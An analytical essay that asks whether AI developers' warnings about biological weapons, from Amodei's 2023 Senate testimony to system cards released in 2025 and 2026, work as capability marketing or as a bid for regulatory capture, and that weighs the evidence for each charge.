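# Are AI companies' bioweapon warnings advertising and a bid for favourable regulation?

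## The warnings and the two charges against them

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have warned that those systems could help people make biological weapons. They have said so in testimony to the US Senate, on their blogs and in the technical documents they publish with new products. Two American developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have issued most of the warnings discussed here.

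Critics reply that the companies are advertising, since a firm that calls its product dangerous also tells customers and investors that it is powerful. They also accuse the companies of seeking regulation that would be tolerable for them but not for their competitors. Critics often make both charges together, and sometimes also doubt the danger itself, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

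### Models, uplift and thresholds

A language model is a program that a developer trains on a very large body of text so that it can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. It can learn biology even if the developer doesn't set out to teach it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussion, so the model picks up virology and genetic engineering along with other subjects.

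Much of the dispute over regulation concerns the difference between closed and open-weight models. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, which lets the developer monitor them, refuse requests and withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its models this way. Open-weight developers therefore mostly cannot comply with a rule that requires them to monitor their users, while closed developers can.

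Biological uplift is how much more a person can do towards making a biological weapon with an AI model than with the other sources available to them, such as a search engine or a textbook. A model that answers many biology questions may still give no uplift if the same answers are in any library. Anthropic uses the word in the same sense, for help towards serious harm that a person could not have got elsewhere. Uplift also depends on the person, since a model might help a student a lot and an experienced virologist not at all, or the reverse.

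A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in a company's own safety policy, at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for non-experts covers models that could significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical education, such as an undergraduate degree, get, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic says its policy requires stronger safeguards both when a model reaches the threshold and when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. Uncertainty about a model is therefore enough to lead to a public announcement about biological weapons.

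### What the developers said

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described a six-month study, carried out with biosecurity experts, of whether current models could supply the harder steps in misusing biology, which require specialised expertise and can't simply be looked up. He wrote that the models could supply some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He expected a substantial risk that in two to three years AI systems would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces", unless developers adopted "appropriate guardrails and mitigations".

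He based the projection on general trends in AI. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold each year, the chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year, with each gain multiplying the others. None of these trends measures biological ability. To link more capable models to help with a weapon, he relied on the study, whose findings he gave only "at a very coarse level of detail" while offering senators a private briefing. There are good reasons not to publish such findings in full, but it meant the public had to take the company's word for them.

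The next day Anthropic published a fuller account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Red teaming means having people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system before an adversary does. Experts had spent more than 150 hours red teaming a version of the model without the public product's monitoring. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone, and could enable tasks that the person could not otherwise do. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and thought they might become a real danger in two to three years "rather than five or more". The experiments it still wanted to run included measuring how much a model speeds up such work compared with a search engine. This is close to the definition of uplift, so in 2023 the company was basing its warning mostly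 on expert judgement.

The forecast was tested, in a sense, in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the new model did clearly better than its predecessor on the company's tests, and that some outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had tried before. The company could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3, but it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required for this model". It called the step precautionary and said it might switch the safeguards off again if further testing showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

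Even careful readers sometimes dropped that hedge. Steven Adler, who once led the testing of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, correctly reported in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) that Anthropic could not rule the ability out. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that the company "has now concluded that extreme harms are possible".

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out long tasks by itself. It rated the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, although it wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its report on the model's testing, that "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice". OpenAI argued that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the High level and that each new one added a little, so a model would at some point cross the threshold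 without any single test showing when.

The test results in the card are mixed. Outside experts who tried to use the model to design new biological threats found no significant uplift beyond existing resources. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that would not refuse their requests. They thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months of work. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member as saying that the company "can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

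*Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) leaves out the word "might", though the article includes it. The article also puts the warning alongside OpenAI's claim that the product is comparable to humans on many projects. When GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI gave its "thinking" version the same rating with nearly the same disclaimer.

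In September 2025 Anthropic explained why it kept warning about AI-assisted biological attacks. "Our aim is not alarmism," the company wrote, and it placed such attacks among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". It acknowledged in a footnote that people inside Anthropic disagree about how large the risk is, and even about whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

The warnings grew stronger over the following winter. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an overview from early 2026, notes that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", whereas a year earlier it had cited only its inability to rule such capabilities out. The company still said it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world. Around the same time, Amodei worried in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that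 "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that sooner or later one of them would use it to kill on a huge scale.

The strongest statement to date came on 9 June 2026 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for the general public, with classifiers that block much of its biology, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, without those blocks. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". By then it was using two biological and chemical thresholds. It treated the model as past CB-1, which concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, although it said it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes that threshold. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, which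 concerns new weapons and depends on whether a model can replace the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It counted weak original thinking against the model, along with poor judgement about its own plans, including a habit of continuing with them after spotting their flaws. The company also could not test in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work. Its strongest single piece of evidence of the model's ability was a tabletop exercise on a crop disease. All six teams used the model, and two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. Anthropic judged the overall risk from new weapons to be "low, but higher than for any previous model". Three days later, access to both forms of the model stopped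 temporarily after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind. Anthropic reached the same two judgements about the successor model in September, again "with some uncertainty".

Amodei's 2023 forecast was roughly on time but only partly borne out. Its window ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and Anthropic's own alerts came just before it and near its end. But Anthropic set the thresholds and chose the tests, and even by its own account the model of June 2026 had not filled in all the missing pieces. The concern had also widened from novices, in the 2025 announcements, to include capable, well-funded teams in June 2026, which is closer to what most of the biosecurity experts interviewed by Transformer said they feared. "The bioweapon warning" is therefore several claims of different strength, and critics and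 defenders ought to say which one they are arguing about.

### Two charges and a question of fact

The critics are mainly advocates of open-source AI, some academics and executives at rival companies. Those who take the warnings seriously include the developers themselves, biosecurity and AI safety organisations such as SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and NTI, and former insiders such as Adler.

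Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony gives grounds for both charges. On the first page he announced a product, telling the senators that Anthropic was "proud to launch our AI model Claude 2". Later he asked Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and he named open-source models as one way dangerous abilities might reach bad actors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with both the warning and the company's sales line that its products are tools "that people can rely on".

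Still, the two charges are easy to separate. A company can profit from a frightening description of its product without wanting any new law. OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent appeared in a launch document, under a policy the company had written for itself, and it did not bind competitors. If OpenAI had exploited the publicity and then lobbied against every AI bill in the country, the regulatory charge would fail, but the advertising charge would be just as strong.

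A warning can also support favourable regulation without advertising the company's own product. After DeepSeek released a powerful model in early 2025, Anthropic tested it. Adler recounts that the company's leaders called it the most concerning model they had tested because it had few if any guardrails against helping with sensitive biological weapons tasks, though they added that it was not yet highly capable at them. This warning is useless as an advertisement for Claude's power because it is about another company's model, and a weak one, but it would be strong support for rules against a foreign, freely downloadable competitor.

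Evidence for the advertising charge would include when and where a company issues its warnings, who hears them, and whether sales or investment follow. Evidence for the regulatory charge would include which rules the company asks for and who would bear their cost. Intent complicates both charges, because a warning can have the effect of an advertisement or a lobbying brief without anyone at the company having planned it.

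None of this evidence measures uplift. A warning can be both advertising and accurate, because a company that had built a dangerous model would have the same commercial reason to mention it as a company that was exaggerating. A company with no ulterior motive can also misread its own tests. Adler separates motive from accuracy better than most. He writes of the DeepSeek warning that Anthropic "obviously has some incentive to say this", then asks what would follow if the company were correct. He also allows that Anthropic may be mistaken about Claude Opus 4, perhaps because laboratory materials are harder to get than knowledge. He thinks such a mistake unlikely.

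A suspect motive is a reason to give a company's word less weight, especially when the company keeps its data private, but it does not show that the model is harmless. Testing that requires trials that compare people who have a model with people who do not, and the results so far are mixed. Participants in Anthropic's own trials wrote much better plans with Claude than with the internet alone, while a laboratory study of 153 novices found no significant benefit. David Relman, a professor of microbiology and immunology at Stanford, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report of September 2026, that scientists had not yet reached a consensus on the level of risk and that they and policymakers were "unprepared" for it.

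## Capability marketing: when a warning also advertises

Capability marketing means presenting a product's danger in a way that advertises its power. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that companies with enormous valuations have to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He adds that if a program can do that, it can surely handle some of your email.

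Serazio was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon insisted this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio thinks the claim can be both sincere and a sales pitch, "intentional or not". He was writing about extinction in general. Biological weapons complicate his argument because hardly any customer wants AI that can help make them.

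### Exaggeration, disclosure and criti-hype

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among AI researchers, defines AI hype as any claim about a system's performance or abilities that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. To count as empirical support, research must be reproducible, its result must hold outside the original experiment, and the wording must describe the result precisely. Developers' biological warnings do rather badly on reproducibility because the companies keep much of the detail private. It is also unclear whether the results hold outside the experiment, since Anthropic itself doesn't know how well uplift on a test carries over to the real world. The warnings do better on wording, since "cannot rule out" is a precise description of not knowing. But the definition doesn't account for why data is missing. A company may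 withhold data because it has little to show or because the data would help an attacker, and outsiders can't tell which.

An exaggerated warning is also an exaggerated product claim, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices those. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about AI systems that cannot do what their sellers claim, notes that the FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and that in 2023 it cautioned companies against claiming abilities beyond those of any current AI. The paper reports no example up to then of the FTC acting against a company for a false claim of that kind. A biological warning would make a difficult first case. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence its model could help a novice, which is not a claim that it could, and few customers could say they had bought ChatGPT expecting help with weapons.

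Honest disclosure is hard to separate from marketing, because some facts are impressive however plainly a company reports them. Anthropic reported, for example, that teams of general biologists using its June 2026 model beat teams with plant-disease specialists. One sign of honest disclosure is that the company also publishes facts that make its product look bad, as Anthropic did in the same document.

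The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argues that candour can also sell in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 column reprinted in The Straits Times. She cites studies going back to the 1940s in which arguments that included their own weaknesses were more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. If she is right, the companies' hedges don't prove their sincerity. But if critics treat both confident and hedged warnings as hype, no wording could count against the charge, so the wording can't support it either. Better evidence would be when the companies issue warnings, to whom, and what they sell alongside them.

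Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* summarises it as criticism that depends on and adds to the hype about the technology it attacks. The paper's example is Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon, who worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. If the software can't read emotions, his worry makes it sound better than it is. It might also lead to a ban on police use at protests that leaves employers free to try the same software on job applicants.

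Someone who spreads criti-hype is a critic who gains nothing from the sale, while a capability marketer is the seller. VICE's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the introduction to a podcast episode about Vinsel's essay, blurs the two by describing ruin as what people predict "when they're selling something". A biology example that fits Vinsel's meaning better is a campaigner for strict AI laws who repeats OpenAI's "High" rating without its disclaimer, spreading the company's claim for free. The label fits only if the claim is inflated. Emotion recognition may be impossible, but language models do answer biology questions. The dispute is over how much the answers help, and calling a biosecurity expert's worry criti-hype takes a side in it.

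### The four premises

Critics seldom spell the marketing argument out. Written in full, it has four premises:

1. People take danger as a sign of power.
2. Investors, governments, recruits or customers reward power.
3. Developers know this.
4. Developers therefore warn more often, or in stronger terms, than the facts justify.

Olson, writing in The Straits Times, cites GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as evidence for the link between danger and power. In 2019 OpenAI said that GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release. It eventually released the model, and by Olson's account the only result was greater intrigue about what OpenAI was building. So holding a product back can attract attention, but it may not persuade buyers, because a business can try a model on its own work instead of guessing its quality from a warning about pathogens. That guess matters more for people who can't run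 such a test, above all investors, who are putting a price on models that don't exist yet.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, offers a theory of why investors respond to talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a human can. The paper calls this talk "deep hype". Ordinary hype rises and fades fairly quickly, but deep hype places its promises so far in the future that nobody can check them now, which keeps attention and investment coming. Vagueness also helps, because different investors can commit to the same broad vision, whereas a narrowly defined technology, such as insulin in the paper's example, has trouble recovering from a failure. The paper also argues that venture capitalists who back companies claiming to safeguard humanity, including those working on AI safety and biosecurity,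 get to look like stewards of the species instead of gamblers.

By this account, biological warnings are rather poor material for deep hype, because a company that wanted an uncheckable claim had better ones available. The warnings concern one narrow ability, and the best known, which Amodei gave in 2023, came with a deadline of two to three years.

The paper is also purely theoretical. It analyses statements and documents by people in the industry and does not measure whether those statements bring in money. Belsunces Gonçalves correctly notes that OpenAI raised the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up while experts were still disputing whether AGI is feasible. But investors heard about the promises and the dangers together, so the round doesn't show which persuaded them. A researcher could test the effect of warnings by comparing valuations, sales or job applications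 after launches with a warning and after similar launches without one. Even that comparison would be seriously confounded, because the model that needs a warning is usually the better model. Olson writes that the strategy has "worked brilliantly", but her column contains no such comparison.

The few available figures suggest that customers pay for a simpler reason, which is that they want tools for programming and office work. Nolan (2026), in the April Fortune newsletter *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it’s starting to turn violent*, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $30 billion early that month. Nolan attributes a change in the company's pricing to surging demand for two such tools, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Warnings about pathogens may have added to that demand, but it's hard to see how they could have added much.

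Warnings have not reliably won governments' goodwill. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, was one of Anthropic's loudest critics, and the company sued the Trump administration over a Pentagon contract and won an injunction. A government could also reward a warning with favourable rules, but that belongs to the separate charge of regulatory capture. As for recruits, at least one employee, Coxon, took the danger seriously and left.

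It is easier to find evidence that AI developers know fear can sell, because the head of one company has accused another of exploiting fear.

### Mythos and the bunker

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. The company said the model was too dangerous for general release. It gave access to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, and said it was working with technology firms to secure their software first.

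Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Punto Informatico's Italian report *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic*. He was speaking on *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the Core Memory podcast. He compared the approach to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on their heads, then offering to sell them a bunker for $100 million. Altman also thought the talk of danger helped to justify leaving control of AI to a small elite.

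Punto Informatico replies that Altman has done the same for years. He signed a letter about the threat of human extinction and told Congress that AI needed regulation. OpenAI also released its own restricted cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos. Nolan reports that the company trained it with fewer restrictions than its standard models and offered it through a trusted access programme, in which a developer vets users and gives approved ones capabilities it withholds from the public. In biology, OpenAI had already given ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 its "High" rating in 2025. If calling a model dangerous and then restricting it is fear-based marketing, OpenAI has practised it in both fields. That doesn't make Altman wrong about Mythos, and his experience may help him recognise the technique.

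His complaint, as Punto Informatico reports it, concerned Mythos as a cybersecurity product, and it applies only partly to biology. The bunker comparison depends on the fact that finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether you mean to repair it or exploit it. A warning that Mythos can break into systems therefore also describes what a security team would pay for. Every large company has software to defend and reason to worry that a criminal will get the tool first, and that fear creates demand that the tool's seller can meet.

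Ordinary companies don't protect themselves against biological weapons by buying a model that could help make one. The nearest equivalents to Mythos's customers are drug companies, vaccine developers and governments with biodefence programmes, whose daily work overlaps with the skills that worry biosecurity experts. This market exists. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI #164* that in the same month OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model tuned for work in the life sciences, to selected parties only. Two months later Anthropic gave vetted partners Mythos 5 without the public version's blocks on biology. A drug company may well read a biological warning as a recommendation and a restricted release as a mark of quality, so Altman's charge still mostly applies to this market.

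Ordinary customers get the warning together with the blocks, which make the product less useful for legitimate biology and may reduce sales. For them, the warning advertises the product only through Serazio's general inference that a machine able to do something terrible must also be able to do ordinary work such as accounting. That inference may persuade some people, but it is much vaguer than a list of flaws in their own operating system.

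Cyber claims are also easier to check than biological ones. Software makers can examine the flaws Mythos found, and in the same week as Anthropic's announcement, the AI security company Aisle claimed that smaller, cheaper models could replicate much of the analysis. A comparable rebuttal in biology takes a controlled trial with human participants, which nobody can run in a week. So an exaggerated biological warning would probably go unrefuted for longer than a cyber one, although it would also bring its author less commercial benefit.

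Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the Mythos affair as "BS from self-delusion" in response to Aisle's post, according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s*. This is a different accusation from Altman's, though people sometimes group the two, because someone who has deluded himself isn't running a marketing strategy. LeCun was talking about Mythos, but if his diagnosis were also right for biology, the warnings could be too strong even if nobody at the company had thought about sales. People who have worried about a danger for years may read ambiguous tests as confirmation. The fourth premise could then be true even though the argument leading up to it failed.

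### Warnings on launch day

Sacks made a broader charge on the All-In podcast in May 2025. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an admiring account on a partisan site, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's announcements showed "a pattern of trying to grab headlines" with the most sensational version of a legitimate concern. His examples included the company's earlier warnings about biological weapons. He accepted that superintelligence and mass unemployment were reasonable worries, but he thought people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for", and he suspected an agenda. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that by October 2025 he was accusing the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which is a charge about laws rather than advertising.

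The timing of the warnings seems to support his complaint about headlines. Amodei warned senators about biological risks two weeks after Anthropic released Claude 2, in testimony that also promoted the model. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, the same month as Sacks's remark. OpenAI gave its first "High" rating for biology when it released ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic gave its strongest warning so far in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Journalists covering any of these products could mention biological weapons in the headline, and Semafor did.

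Safety procedures could explain most of the overlap between warnings and product launches. Companies test a model shortly before release, and their safety policies tie the safeguards to the results. Any stronger safeguards have to be running when the public gets the model, and a company can hardly install classifiers that refuse questions without telling users why. Publishing a finding months after launch would cause a scandal, and publishing it on launch day is roughly what a critic of corporate secrecy would ask for.

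Frequent launches also make coincidences likely. If a company releases something every two months, every day is within about a month of a launch, so a warning on a random date will look well timed.

Warnings that no policy required, such as Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and Anthropic's defence of its biological concerns in September 2025, support Sacks's complaint more strongly because the company chose their timing as well as their wording. Policies also don't determine how prominently a company announces a result. Anthropic could have reported the Mythos findings only in a technical document, but it also made what Olson in The Straits Times calls a "slick video". The companies wrote the policies themselves, so even the warnings those policies require are partly the companies' choice. Still, writing a testing policy and then waiting for a model to approach the threshold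 is an indirect way to get publicity.

Olson and Serazio also point to Anthropic's planned stock-market flotation, and Serazio to OpenAI's as well. A company about to sell shares has a stronger reason to sound powerful. That can't explain why the warnings began, because Anthropic was already giving them in 2023, but it might explain some of the warnings in 2026.

The evidence so far concerns when companies issue warnings, while the fourth premise is about whether those warnings overstate the risk. One check is whether a company took the most alarming position its own tests allowed. In June 2026 Anthropic could have declared that its new model had crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It had called the judgement much less clear than before, so few outsiders could have contradicted it, but it still concluded that the model fell short. OpenAI volunteered in 2025 that it lacked definitive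 evidence. Olson's point about candour weakens this argument a little, since a modest warning may persuade better than a lurid one. But a company that wanted above all to impress investors would probably have made the stronger claim when it could. Even the modest warnings may still overstate the uplift.

### Whether fear puts people off

The companies' defenders might reply that frightening people is a bad way to sell them things, and polls give this some support. Nolan cites an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 26% of voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Only Iran and the Democratic Party were less popular. A Gallup poll the following month found that excitement about AI among Generation Z had fallen from 36% to 22% in a year, while anger had risen from 22% to 31%.

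Nolan partly blames the companies, whose executives have warned for years about AI's dangers, including bioweapons. But Gallup attributed the anger to fears about entry-level jobs, and Nolan also lists AI's environmental harm, its use in war and the lawsuits over psychological harm. The polls show that many people dislike AI, but they don't isolate the effect of biological warnings, which could be close to zero.

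The dislike may not matter much commercially either. In the same newsletter, Nolan calls fear "pretty effective marketing", which could be true despite the dislike if the people who resent AI are not the ones who buy it in bulk. A voter with a low opinion of the technology can still work for a firm that subscribes to Claude. An account called Roon, which Nolan says many believe belongs to an OpenAI researcher, offered another explanation that April. Roon wrote that the laboratories were burning "the commons on public trust" to win minor points against one another. A company that gives a warning gets the attention, while the whole industry shares the resulting distrust. Each company can therefore gain from frightening people even if all of them would do better to stop, so bad polls don't refute the claim that the warnings are marketing.

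Some of the harm falls on individuals, however. In the same month, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house, and the man police arrested had a manifesto warning of human extinction from AI.

In July 2026 Anthropic used danger in an advertisement, a 90-second film from its campaign "There's Hope in Hard Questions". The film showed burning homes, gravestones and facial-recognition surveillance, and raised the question of whether people can trust AI. NDTV Profit's *Doomsday Or Safety?* (2026) reports that many viewers thought it looked like a trailer for a disaster film, and Altman said he had taken it for satire. According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman mocks Anthropic's ‘hard questions’ campaign*, Anthropic drew the questions from a survey of 52,000 people in the United States and from the comments of more than 81,000 Claude users, and promised to report publicly on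 its progress in answering them. Most, if not all, of the fears in the campaign were therefore ones the audience already had.

The film is a strange fit for the theory because it promotes Anthropic's character, as the company that will face hard questions, and doesn't boast about what Claude can do. A company could use danger in this way to sell a fairly weak model. A biological warning can likewise reassure a cautious buyer, such as a hospital or a government department, that the developer looks for problems before its customers find them. That reassurance may matter more to such a buyer than any hint of superhuman biology, and critics who discuss only how powerful the models are miss it.

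Serazio studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In his examples, people use AI to organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or prepare a eulogy. Companies mostly sell convenience in these commercials, which suggests that their marketing departments don't expect danger to win over households. Investors, however, are a different audience with other sources of information.

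## Regulatory capture: what the accusation means and what would prove it

Lawmakers also hear the warnings, and unlike customers and investors, they can make rules that bind a company's competitors. Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture usually mean that the companies talk about danger to get such rules. Economists and political scientists define the term more strictly, and under their definitions an accuser has a good deal to prove.

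### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in a 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*), though many people assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. An industry with enough political influence can use the state to keep newcomers out. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which by his account had not let a single new major airline start up since its creation in 1938.

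Capture can also weaken regulation. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers, federal investigators found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated. Its inspectors had also rubber-stamped reports. Those companies wanted less oversight and did not need regulation to keep out rivals.

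Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research distinguishes a narrow sense of regulatory capture, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that supervise them, from a broad one, in which special interests influence any kind of state intervention. In the broad sense almost all successful lobbying is capture, even lobbying for a good law. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought people diagnosed capture far too easily. They reserved the word for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. By that standard, an accuser has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest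 Brokers in AI Regulation*, repeat Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture.

Motive alone can't prove regulatory capture in the strict sense, because the charge includes the claim that the public loses. Critics who allege it therefore also need a view on how much AI models help people carry out biological attacks. If AI makes such attacks much easier, a law that restricts the models could hurt open-weight developers, enrich Anthropic and still be in the public interest.

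### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on biological testing and reporting. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%, which may be more than its whole profit. The large firm might well support this law even if it complains about the paperwork.

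Whether the large firm gains overall depends on how much new business it wins. If it keeps 40 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs $50 million in new sales every year to cover the cost of the duty, which is half of what the small firm sells. Driving out one small competitor would hardly be worth that cost, but driving out twenty would be.

If the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the example reverses, and the large firm pays while the small one doesn't. The large firm keeps a little protection, because a growing competitor has to pay the $20 million once its revenue passes the threshold, but by then that is only 4% of its revenue.

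Regulation can also favour a company over rivals of its own size. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024), which draws on interviews with policy experts, cites a former congressional staffer who said that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. In the example, the law adds no costs for a company that already spends the $20 million voluntarily, but an equally large rival that skipped the tests has to pay the full amount. An exemption for small firms wouldn't remove this advantage. This explanation also fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than the one about size, since both already run extensive biological tests. Some duties can't be met however much a company spends, such as a duty on open-weight developers to monitor their users.

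There are also reasons to doubt that AI companies think this way. In *Law Proofing the Future*, which argues against most new technology laws, Dickinson expects the largest technology firms to shape whatever rules legislators write. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. Large firms have more often exploited existing rules. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, since that cost already keeps nearly everyone out. That is right about companies that train the largest models, but less convincing for the many smaller ones that adapt someone else's open-weight model, because they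 never pay for the training run and a $20 million duty could put them out of business.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how two groups with nothing else in common can support the same law. When American towns banned Sunday sales of alcohol, Baptists backed the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because they had no legal competition that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that made the bootleggers money, and the two groups never had to meet.

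The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous as the Baptists, and chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors, as the bootleggers. He expected the bootleggers to win. R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

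On biological weapons, the Baptists would be organisations such as SecureBio and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the bootleggers would be the developers of closed models. Yandle's bootleggers didn't make the moral case for regulation themselves, but Anthropic does, and it would also collect any profit. Its staff have included people like Jacob Coxon, who was frightened enough to resign. An outsider can't easily tell which group such a company belongs to, and it may belong to both.

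The theory also leaves open whether the Baptists are right. If Sunday drinking did a lot of harm, the ban was a good law that also happened to benefit bootleggers. Andreessen's argument gives lawmakers a reason to check whether a rule has features that only the bootleggers need, such as an expensive licence that involves no testing, but not to assume that the danger is imaginary.

### Information capture

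In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for what happens when companies submit so much technical material to an agency that its officials struggle to process it, and groups with fewer resources give up trying to follow. AI companies' warnings about biology create a similar dependence on the companies, but because too little information is available. The companies hold the test results and the public sees a selection.

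Wei and colleagues treat flooding regulators with information and withholding it as separate kinds of influence. In their interviews, only one expert raised information overload, but nine described companies withholding or selecting information. Their examples included OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and secrecy about training data. Companies have a much better justification for secrecy in biology, which makes the government's dependence on them for information harder to reduce. When Amodei offered senators a private briefing in 2023, they had no other source for his study's findings.

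This kind of dependence could distort policy in either direction. A company could exaggerate its results to get strict rules or understate them to avoid regulation. Governments can reduce the dependence by testing models themselves, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. But *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites reporting that the institute often doesn't disclose its results or whether the company acted on them. Officials may then be well informed while everyone else still has to take claims about the models on trust.

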